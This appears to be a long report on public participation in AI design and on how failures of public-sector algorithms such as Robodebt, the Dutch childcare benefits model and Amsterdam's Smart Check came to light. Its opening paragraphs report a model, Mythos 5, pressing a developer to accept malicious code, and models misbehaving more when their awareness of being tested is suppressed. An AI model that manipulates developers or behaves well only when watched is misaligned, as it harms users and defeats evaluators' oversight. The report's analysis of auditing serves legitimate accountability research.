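Bad results remain informative. Mythos 5 did press a real developer to accept malicious code, whatever it believed about its situation. Clean results, which are the ones a developer will want to publish, are weaker evidence than they seem.

Chiodo suggests sampling what models do when nothing signals that they are being observed, for example in records of ordinary use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this finds problems only after they have happened. Auditors could also rerun a test after suppressing the internal signals that seem to represent awareness of being tested. Anthropic did this in 2025 with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour increased in some tests. An outside auditor would need access to the model's internal workings to repeat the experiment, but METR's reviewers had only a written report.

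## Does taking part give affected people any power?

Professionals make most of the judgements in audits and assessments. A rejected job applicant appears in them as a row of data, if at all. Supporters of public participation want people like her to help decide how organisations build and use AI, or whether they use it. So far, most organisations that invite participation have asked people for their opinions but kept the decisions for themselves.

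### Why ask the people affected?

People who live with a system often know things that its designers do not. Data & Society (2023) argues that data scientists often lack the context to understand the real-world effects of their design choices. City planners had the same problem long before AI. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes planners in Denver who thought poor residents needed shopping lessons because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up new sources of credit.

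Another reason is fairness. If software wrongly rejects a claim, the claimant may go without rent money, while the software's designer loses nothing. On this view, claimants should have a say even if their advice does not improve the system. The last common reason is legitimacy, since people may accept a decision more readily if they helped make it.

These reasons for involving affected people call for different kinds of participation. If an agency only wants their knowledge, a few good interviews may be enough. If it wants to be fair, it has to give them some share of the decision. Legitimacy is the easiest reason to abuse, because an organisation can win acceptance by only appearing to listen.

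### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein had advised the US housing department on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme to improve poor neighbourhoods. She defined participation as power and ranked eight kinds by how much each let people determine the result. The table applies her ranking to hiring software.

| Rung | Arnstein's group | What an employer might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Put applicants on a panel to endorse a tool it has already bought |
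| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Coach rejected applicants to please the software |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Tell applicants about the tool |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Survey applicants about it |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Give applicants two seats on a committee of ten |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Agree the rules with an applicants' organisation, and change them only by agreement |
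| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Give applicants' representatives most of the votes |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Hand the whole selection process to the applicants' organisation |

Informing and consulting people can be useful first steps. Arnstein called them tokenism when people get nothing more, because nobody has to act on what they say.

In Philadelphia, residents gained more power over the Model Cities programme after community leaders threatened a protest. The city had written a funding application of more than 400 pages and asked the leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The threat won them time to read it, and they rewrote the section on participation. The residents' organisation ended up with five of the 11 seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers. The programme's staff also had to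 settle any disagreement with the residents before sending a plan to the city council. By Arnstein's count, only about 15 of the first 75 cities shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of those cities angry residents had forced the change.

Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation has limits, some of which she acknowledged. It treats residents as one group, although they disagree among themselves. The same arrangement can also belong on different rungs depending on the motive, since a mayor might hire a local activist for her knowledge or to keep her quiet. The top rung is not always the right goal either, because complete control by one affected group could be unfair to another.

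### What most projects offer

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 research papers on AI systems that researchers had designed with some form of participation, and interviewed 12 of the authors. They found that:

- all 80 projects let participants influence the user interface;
- eight gave them a say in the system's scope and purpose;
- eight let them influence the model, for example by choosing what information it used;
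- 18 went back to the same people more than once;
- none let them rule out using AI.

The last finding partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. If participants had rejected AI at the start, there would probably have been no AI system to write about. But several interviewees confirmed that they could usually discuss only how to use AI, because their managers or funders had already decided to use it. They also had little time, and one said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours."

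*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a more recent survey, looks more encouraging. It catalogues 131 participatory AI projects and classes 39 as community-led and only six as public consultation. However, it includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so it leaves out many of the weak cases common in the earlier review. Its searches were mainly in English and German, and much of the evidence comes from what projects publish about themselves. It shows that stronger forms of participation exist but not how common they are. Even in these projects, people seldom took part in building the model. They took part in defining the problem in 85 projects, in training the model in 16 and in developing it in nine.

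Companies appear to give affected people less power. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people at commercial AI companies and three outside experts. They found a piecemeal approach that gave participants no power to decide anything. The method interviewees mentioned most was asking outsiders, usually experts, for feedback on a product. Participation was expensive, nobody was clearly responsible for it, and staff got little credit for it. General-purpose models made it harder still, because a company cannot easily invite the people affected when it doesn't know how customers will use the model.

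The twelve interviews cannot represent the whole industry, and they took place in late 2022 and early 2023, before several larger experiments. But the researchers mostly picked people with an interest in participation, who should have known about any good examples.

Groves and colleagues also placed the methods that interviewees named on Arnstein's ladder of participation, and classed citizens' juries, audits and impact assessments as forms of citizen power. That seems too generous. A company can ignore a jury's verdict, so a method's place on the ladder depends on what the company must do with the result.

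### A food charity's rule

The most thorough attempt to let people write an algorithm comes from Pittsburgh. Volunteers for the charity 412 Food Rescue drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations, largely because busy staff did what was convenient. The charity wanted an algorithm to help choose, but someone had to decide how to weigh a recipient's need against the volunteers' driving time.

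Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to decide. Over a year, 23 participants helped to build the rule:

1. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, given facts such as local poverty and distance.
2. Software learned a personal scoring model from the answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and those who finished the study chose whichever model represented them better.
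3. For every new donation, each person's model ranked all the eligible organisations.
4. The system combined the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives more points for higher places. With three organisations, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none.
5. A member of staff saw the 12 organisations with the most points and made the final choice.

Suppose one model ranks three organisations A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. Under the Borda rule, A gets two points, B three and C one, so B wins. The rule tends to favour options that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others dislike.

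The researchers then ran the rule on 1,760 past donations and compared the results with what staff had done.

| | Staff's choices | Participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Inequality between organisations (0 is equal, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
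| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

These results are good, but the study does not show that participation caused them, because it compared an algorithm with overworked staff. To measure what the participants added, the researchers would have needed a second algorithm written by experts alone. Choosing eligible recipients at random, regardless of need, spread donations even more evenly, with a score of 32. The test also used old records, so it could not show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips. Lee and colleagues planned to try the rule in practice later.

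The participants gained real influence, but not equally. Nearly all of them thought some groups should count for more than others, and on average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Three staff members shared the staff votes, while eight people shared those of the recipient organisations, so one staff member's model counted for about as much as five from recipient organisations. The people who eat the food had no vote. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers relied on the recipient organisations to speak for them. The project came close to a partnership for those organisations, but the charity could still drop the rule at any time.

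### A thousand Americans and a chatbot

Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles for how they should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers from the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to help write one in 2023. Participants submitted 1,127 statements proposing principles and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals.

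The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. To choose among these, software sorted the participants into two groups based on how they voted, estimated the share of each group that agreed with each statement, and multiplied the two shares. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723.

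Multiplying the two groups' approval rates protects the smaller group. If 95% of the larger group likes a statement but only 40% of the smaller one does, the score is 0.38 and the statement fails. If the larger group is twice as large, about 77% of all participants liked the statement, so it would have easily won an ordinary vote.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring method answers part of this objection, but it protects only the groups that the software happens to find. Deaf people, for example, might be spread across both groups and be too few to block a principle that harms them. The method also discards whatever divides people, including many of the questions that most need an answer. It does not settle what the chatbot should do when two popular principles conflict, which Huang and colleagues left to the model.

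The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles.

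Participants shaped the text, but the researchers controlled the process. The researchers wrote the opening examples and set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's. They also removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. Participants could not require Anthropic to use the result. According to the company's model card for Claude 3, published in 2024, Anthropic added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. This was consultation on Arnstein's ladder, though it had a visible effect.

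OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, asking about 1,000 people from several countries to judge its models' answers. It published the resulting changes to its rules and explained why it had rejected others. The company still decided alone, but participants could at least see how it had responded to their views.

### Assemblies and public comments

A citizens' assembly gives people more time to think. Organisers draw residents by lot, adjust the selection to match the population, let members question experts, and ask them to agree on recommendations. These usually go to politicians as advice, and often only if more than 75% of members support them, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). In Ireland, a parliamentary committee formally reviews the recommendations and reports to the government. An Irish assembly's advice on abortion went through this process and led to the 2018 referendum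 that removed the constitutional ban.

Assemblies on AI have had no comparable route. In early 2024 Belgium, then chairing meetings of EU governments, brought together 60 residents for three weekends to discuss Europe's long-term approach to AI. Negotiators had already agreed the main terms of the EU AI Act in December 2023. Evidence that any assembly on AI has changed a law or a product is hard to find, and organisers seldom report what happened to each recommendation.

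Ordinary public consultations reach more people but have their own problems. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited comments on AI policy. It concluded that much of what people said was lost as officials turned the comments into policy. It also found that governments had done too little to publicise the consultations or give people the information they needed to respond.

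### Free labour and cover

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Mona Sloane and colleagues divide participation into work, consultation and justice, as Groves and colleagues recount. People who label images or look for a chatbot's faults improve the product, often without pay or credit. Sloane and colleagues use the term "participation washing" for when a company calls this work participation and so gets free labour and a good reputation.

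Some company staff interviewed by Groves and colleagues had the same worry. One described being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, and recalled colleagues treating a conversation with a few Black people as proof that a product was fair. Delgado and colleagues found a related shortcut, in which a person or software stands in for the people affected. Some researchers now ask language models to play the part of users. These simulated users cost almost nothing to consult and, unlike the people they stand in for, cannot organise a protest.

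Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, see some value in participation but warn that a community can help build a product that later harms it. They also count staying away as a form of participation, which makes sense because people who cannot refuse have little bargaining power.

The usual reply to these criticisms is that participation can be honest if the organisation accepts some conditions beforehand. It should state in writing which decisions are open and what it will do with people's answers. It should pay people for their time, as Lee and colleagues did at $10 an hour, and let them reject the system altogether. Arnstein's account supports this, since she found that partnership worked best when residents had an organised group behind them, pay for their leaders, and money to hire and dismiss their own experts.

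A written commitment matters most, because pay alone can turn participants into low-paid consultants. Without a commitment, even a clear refusal may have no effect. Amsterdam, for example, went ahead with a trial of a welfare algorithm that its council of welfare clients had opposed. But few organisations will promise to obey a group they have not heard from. A more realistic promise would be to pause the project after an objection and publish a reasoned answer, with someone outside the project deciding whether the answer is good enough.

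Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, went further and did not need a promise. It collected recordings of Māori speakers to build its own language technology and kept control of them, so outside companies need its permission to use them. This is close to Arnstein's top rung. It was possible because the community owned something that developers wanted, which is rarely true of people who apply for jobs or benefits.

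### Who takes part, and can they judge?

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, often picking people who were easy to reach. Asking for volunteers instead favours people with free time. All but one of the food charity's participants were white.

Drawing names at random avoids both problems but can miss the people most at risk. If 2% of adults claim a certain disability benefit, a representative sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them, and an assembly of 60 will probably include one. A random sample of all adults suits a question that concerns everyone, such as how a chatbot should discuss politics. For a benefits algorithm, drawing names from the claimants would be better.

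The food charity's participants had no background in programming, but they could say how far a volunteer should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood. Companies sometimes argue that lay people cannot judge technical questions, but this question is about values, and engineers have no special ability to answer it. The model learned for each participant also usually predicted that person's later choices fairly well, though accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%.

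This kind of participation has limits. The charity's rule used only about eight facts, and people would struggle to weigh hundreds. People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. One member of the charity's staff gave most weight to travel time when she compared particular organisations, but to poverty and income when she wrote general rules. People also need to know their options. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers asked for playgrounds, and suggests that they might have asked for health insurance had they known it was possible. Independent advisers would help with this more than a short briefing from the company that built the system.

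### Rights that need no invitation

An organisation decides whether to hold a consultation, whom to invite and when to end it. But a person with a right to complain or appeal can start the process herself, and somebody has to answer. If software refuses her a benefit, she may get the money by appealing, but not by answering a survey about the software.

Appeals have weaknesses that consultation does not. They come after the harm and usually correct one decision at a time, and people cannot use them to dispute whether the agency should have bought the system. Like complaints under New York's hiring law, appeals also depend on people knowing that software was involved.

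Gaikwad and colleagues suggest testing any AI policy with four questions: who is affected, what harm someone tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct it. Governments tend to answer the first two sooner. North Carolina has rules in force for identifying the AI systems the state runs, but specific procedures for challenging and correcting those systems' decisions are still only recommendations. A 2024 US federal memorandum required agencies to notify people about AI and let them opt out in some cases. Its 2025 replacement kept appeals but removed both requirements, so some people may have a right to appeal a decision without learning that AI influenced it.

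Few laws require participation above the lower rungs of Arnstein's ladder. European rules on impact assessments encourage organisations to consult the people affected but mostly don't require it. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Informing people is the ladder's third rung. The Act also lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems.

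Employment law in some places gives affected people more power. In Germany, an employer that wants to introduce software capable of monitoring staff needs the agreement of the works council, a body that employees elect. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Since 2021 the council has also had a stronger right to bring in an expert on AI at the employer's expense. This gives workers a partnership with technical help, much as Philadelphia's residents had, and it doesn't depend on a manager inviting them. But a works council represents existing employees, so rejected job applicants have no vote in choosing it.

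Collective action can win similar powers without a special law. American film and television writers went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, and their new contract stopped studios from requiring them to use AI. The Houston teachers who defeated the software that rated them had their union's support in court. Both groups already had an organisation, money and a way to put pressure on their employers.

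Job applicants and benefit claimants seldom have any of these, so they gain most when someone else can act for them. EU data protection law allows non-profit organisations to complain on a person's behalf. Agencies could also make better use of individual appeals by publishing how many succeed and why. If half of the successful appeals against a benefits system involved the same mistake, a claimants' group would have good grounds to demand a correction for everyone affected, including those who never appealed.

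## What exposed the known failures?

People who appeal against a wrong decision are often the first to notice a faulty system, but each of them sees only one case, so somebody else has to realise that the cases are alike. In the three largest failures described here, lawyers and reporters did that after officials had failed to act on warnings. In Rotterdam a public audit office warned about the system, and in Amsterdam the city found the fault in its own trial.

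| System | Scale | Who brought the problem to light | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dutch childcare benefits**, mostly 2013–2019 | Nearly 35,000 parents wrongly accused | A lawyer, the ombudsman, reporters and members of parliament | The government resigned; at least €30,000 for each recognised victim |
| **Robodebt, Australia**, 2015–2019 | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | Benefit recipients, reporters and legal aid lawyers | Refunds and compensation |
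| **Rotterdam's welfare fraud model**, 2017–2021 | About 30,000 people scored | The city's audit office, then reporters | The city stopped using the model |
| **Dutch student-grant checks**, 2012–2023 | More than 350,000 students scored | Reporters | Penalties reversed for about 10,000 students; compensation |
| **Amsterdam's Smart Check**, piloted in 2023 | Nearly 1,600 applications | The city itself | The city dropped the model |

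### Legal advice that went nowhere

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check, and a foreign nationality raised a claimant's risk score. Under the rules of the time, as officials applied them, a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family a whole year's benefit. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that most of the affected parents were migrants or the children of migrants.

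Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the families, noticed a pattern in 2014. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families and recommended compensation. One of the authority's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, gave similar advice that year, but her managers set it aside. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, along with two persistent members of parliament, made it a national scandal in 2018 and 2019. The courts were little help until October 2019, when the highest administrative court stopped upholding the all-or-nothing repayments. The government resigned in January 2021.

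Robodebt used arithmetic that anyone could check. Australia's welfare agency took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income. Her average would be A$500 a fortnight, so the agency would conclude she had hidden A$500 in every fortnight of unemployment. Unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old, it would send her a debt notice.

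Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that social security law did not allow income averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the proposal put to ministers left out the 2014 warning, and that officials misled the ombudsman when he investigated in 2017. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that averaging was unlawful, but the department left that advice in draft.

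Individual appeals did not stop Robodebt either. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that debts based on income averaging were unlawful. The agency did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and other people went on paying. Recipients shared their stories online, reporters covered them, and Victoria Legal Aid brought two test cases. In November 2019 the government conceded the second case and stopped using averaging. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion unlawfully. It refunded what it had collected, settled a class action for A$112 million, and agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million.

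A better audit would have added little in either country, since competent people had already identified the fault. They had no power to stop the system, and they reported to managers who would have had to admit an expensive mistake. An outside body, such as a court or parliament, had to force the managers to act.

### Rotterdam's auditors and reporters

Rotterdam scored welfare recipients on how likely they were to be breaking the rules and used the scores to pick people to investigate. In April 2021 the city's audit office warned that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. Reporters from the radio programme Argos covered the model in December 2021, which led to questions in the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2022).

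The auditors had identified a risk, but reporters were the ones who measured it. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the model and in 2023 published evidence that it was biased against women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers. The model's scores took account of clothing and fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether the model singled out vulnerable groups.

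The audit office deserves the credit for Rotterdam's suspension of the model. The Pulitzer Center credits this investigation with forcing the suspension, but the investigation's findings came about two years later. In August 2022 an advisory council of academics, the Algoritmeadviesraad, began work in the city. The people the model picked out appear to have received no compensation, perhaps because nobody measured the bias while the model was in use.

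### How the grant checks led to redress

Dutch students get a larger grant if they live away from their parents. To find cheats, the student finance agency, DUO, gave students risk points for being younger, for attending a vocational college, and for living close to their parents. Staff then worked down the list of scored students and chose whom to visit at home. The scoring used no machine learning and did not include ethnicity as a factor. A law about AI could easily fail to cover such a system, and the preamble to the EU AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

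In June 2023 the news programme NOS op 3 and the investigative newsroom Investico reported that students from ethnic minorities faced accusations noticeably more often. They had spoken to 32 lawyers and examined 376 cases, according to Dutch News' *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*. The education minister immediately replaced the risk scores with random checks. In a 2024 letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, the Dutch Ministry of Education admitted that officials had failed to deal properly with warnings of possible bias between 2010 and 2022.

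Two outside audits followed, and the second could conclude more because it had better data. The accounting firm PwC had no information about students' backgrounds, so it used the make-up of their neighbourhoods instead. It could conclude only that students in areas with many migrant families had probably faced more checks than their risk scores justified. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, then obtained figures from the national statistics office. It found that the rule had labelled students with a non-European migration background high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and that staff had picked them for home visits six times as often.

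The people reviewing the computer's list had therefore made its bias worse. The auditors found no sign that this was deliberate. Instructions to skip student houses, for example, could have caused it. This is a problem for laws that rely on human oversight to correct a machine, because the overseers need testing too. DUO could have found part of the problem much earlier, because it had checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017. A later analysis of the results showed that age and type of education were poor predictors of cheating.

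In October 2024 a court threw out the evidence against one student because DUO had selected her through a discriminatory process. She was also a victim of the childcare benefits scandal, according to Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*. About 80 similar cases were pending. Two weeks later the Dutch Ministry of Education announced that it would reverse every fine and repayment demand resulting from the risk-based checks since 2012. This meant repaying some students who had cheated, which the minister accepted because the evidence against them was unlawful too.

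In April 2026 the Dutch Ministry of Education (2026) accepted liability for the harm as well. It plans to offer €500 to students who only had a home visit and €2,000 plus interest to those it penalised. Penalised students can ask for an individual assessment instead. The scheme should cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and finish in 2030. DUO will run the scheme, although some former students doubt that DUO can judge their claims objectively.

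Reporters exposed the checks, the audit with good data made the discrimination hard to dispute, and the court created pressure to act. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on ethnicity. The researchers' software sorts people into clusters and looks for one that the rule treats unusually harshly. In DUO's records, it found a cluster with many vocational students who lived near their parents, which matched the groups that national statistics had shown to be worst affected. An agency could run this check routinely, but the researchers already knew the answer, and someone who didn't would still have to work out why the cluster mattered.

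### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, when the childcare benefits scandal was already national news. The model would screen each welfare application and flag those that an investigator should review, a job that caseworkers did by hand. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

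Smart Check had many safeguards. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, and left out gender, nationality and postcodes. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official entry in the Algorithm Register, the city also assessed the effects on data protection and human rights, and drew on the framework that the Dutch Court of Audit had applied to nine algorithms. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's own privacy advisers approved the project.

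After several meetings, the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients and their advocates, advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through an algorithm was disproportionate. The city removed age and some other variables in response to the council's criticism, but continued.

Two months later, a test on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants, showed that the model was biased. It wrongly flagged 177 of every 1,000 applicants without Dutch nationality, compared with 137 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants. The city had chosen this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By another measure, the model was biased against Dutch applicants, since 40% of its flags for them were wrong, compared with 33% for other applicants, according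 to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. If groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, correcting one of these gaps tends to widen the other.

The city retrained the model after changing the weights of past cases. For people with non-Western nationalities, it gave less weight to cases in which they had made serious errors and more to cases in which they had not. It did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. The gap nearly vanished, but when the city tried the model on real applications in spring and summer 2023, bias appeared in the other direction.

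| | Caseworkers | First model | Retrained model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sex with more wrongly flagged applicants** | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |
| **Nationality with more wrongly flagged applicants** | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Dutch |

Nobody has fully explained the reversal, and in a pilot of this size it could be due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of 800 men and 17% of 800 women, the gap would be about the size reported. A model that treated both sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in ten.

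Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. One likely reason is that more than half of the cases used to train it had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. But openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. The platform describes the bias analysis as inconclusive.

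According to both accounts, the project ended because the city could not show that the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, although some of the staff had wanted another year to improve the model. He later told the city council that a pilot with an "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify.

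### Did the safeguards work?

On a favourable reading, Amsterdam did what Rotterdam and DUO had not. It tested for bias before and during the trial, published what it was doing, and stopped when the results were bad. It gave reporters its code and documents as soon as they asked. Fewer than 1,600 applications went through the model, whereas DUO's rule ran for 11 years. The testing also revealed bias among caseworkers that nobody had measured before.

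Critics reply that the city spent four years and at least €500,000 on the project, and dropped it 20 months after the people affected had told it to. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the city had used every responsible AI tool on a fundamentally bad idea. City council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, later wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to residents.

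The favourable reading is right about the pilot, because an objection is not evidence of bias and the city could not have known how the retrained model would behave without trying it. But the Participation Council's main complaint was that the project was disproportionate, which no bias test could have settled. The elected city council could have debated that complaint in 2022, when stopping would have been cheaper. Instead, the project continued through all its approvals and assessments, and stopped only when a bad test result reached a politician who would have had to defend the model in public.

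Neither reading helps the applicants much. The city went back to using caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. It also abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, saying that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city's executive appoints the members of a new advisory council and must consider its advice but does not have to follow it. Former members of the old council cannot join.

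### Naming companies in public

All these cases concern governments, and none has a comparison group. The best before-and-after evidence that public audits change products comes from face-analysis software. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each product got the person's sex wrong for less than 1% of lighter-skinned men and for between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

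Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* in 2019. They added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first audit had not named. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Megvii (Face++)** | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| **IBM** | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| **Microsoft** | 20.8% | 1.5% |
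| **Amazon** | Not tested | 31.4% |
| **Kairos** | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the audit had released new versions and cut their errors sharply, while the two it had not named, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates about as high as the others had at the start. This is good evidence that the audit made a difference, because Amazon and Kairos should have done better if the whole industry had been improving.

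The comparison is limited, however, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos the first time, so they may have improved from an even worse position. It also covers only five companies, and the researchers did not choose the named ones at random. The named companies knew what kind of test to expect, so they may have improved more on official portraits than on, say, blurred security camera images. A lower error rate also does not settle whether anyone should use the software, since the police can misuse an accurate product too.

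The audit also had advantages that audits of hiring or welfare systems usually lack. Anyone could buy access to the products, the right answers were known, and the same photographs could be used to test every company's product. Correcting the errors also improved the products for paying customers, whereas admitting the errors in Robodebt meant refunding hundreds of millions of dollars, so it is not surprising that the software companies responded to publicity faster than the Australian government did.

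### Failures that never happened

Reporters or lawyers played a large part in most of these cases, and official safeguards failed in most of them. These cases alone can't show whether the safeguards are useful, because a system that a review stops early harms nobody and rarely makes the news.

Suppose governments design 100 harmful systems, internal reviews quietly stop 80 of them, and reporters expose ten of the remaining 20. The public record would show only those ten, so reviews would appear to fail every time and the press to succeed every time, even though reviews stopped 80 systems and the press missed ten.

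The real proportions are unknown and could be much worse for the safeguards. The ten systems that nobody exposed would also be missing from the record. Failures are more likely to surface when they hurt many people in a similar way and some of them have lawyers, as the students did. According to Holstege and colleagues, the chair of the Dutch data protection authority has warned that discriminatory rule-based algorithms are "around every corner" in the government's executive agencies.

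The few known successes came to light because somebody disclosed them. The press found out about Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, and the West Midlands committee publishes its papers. Most organisations have a reason to keep such results private, since admitting that a project was biased invites criticism even if it hurt nobody.

Public registers could fill part of this gap if agencies kept entries for the systems they abandon and explained why they stopped. Amsterdam's Algorithm Register still has an entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025 and marked as out of use, but it does not explain why the city stopped. The entry lists fairer treatment and better accuracy among the model's advantages and does not give the results of the pilot.
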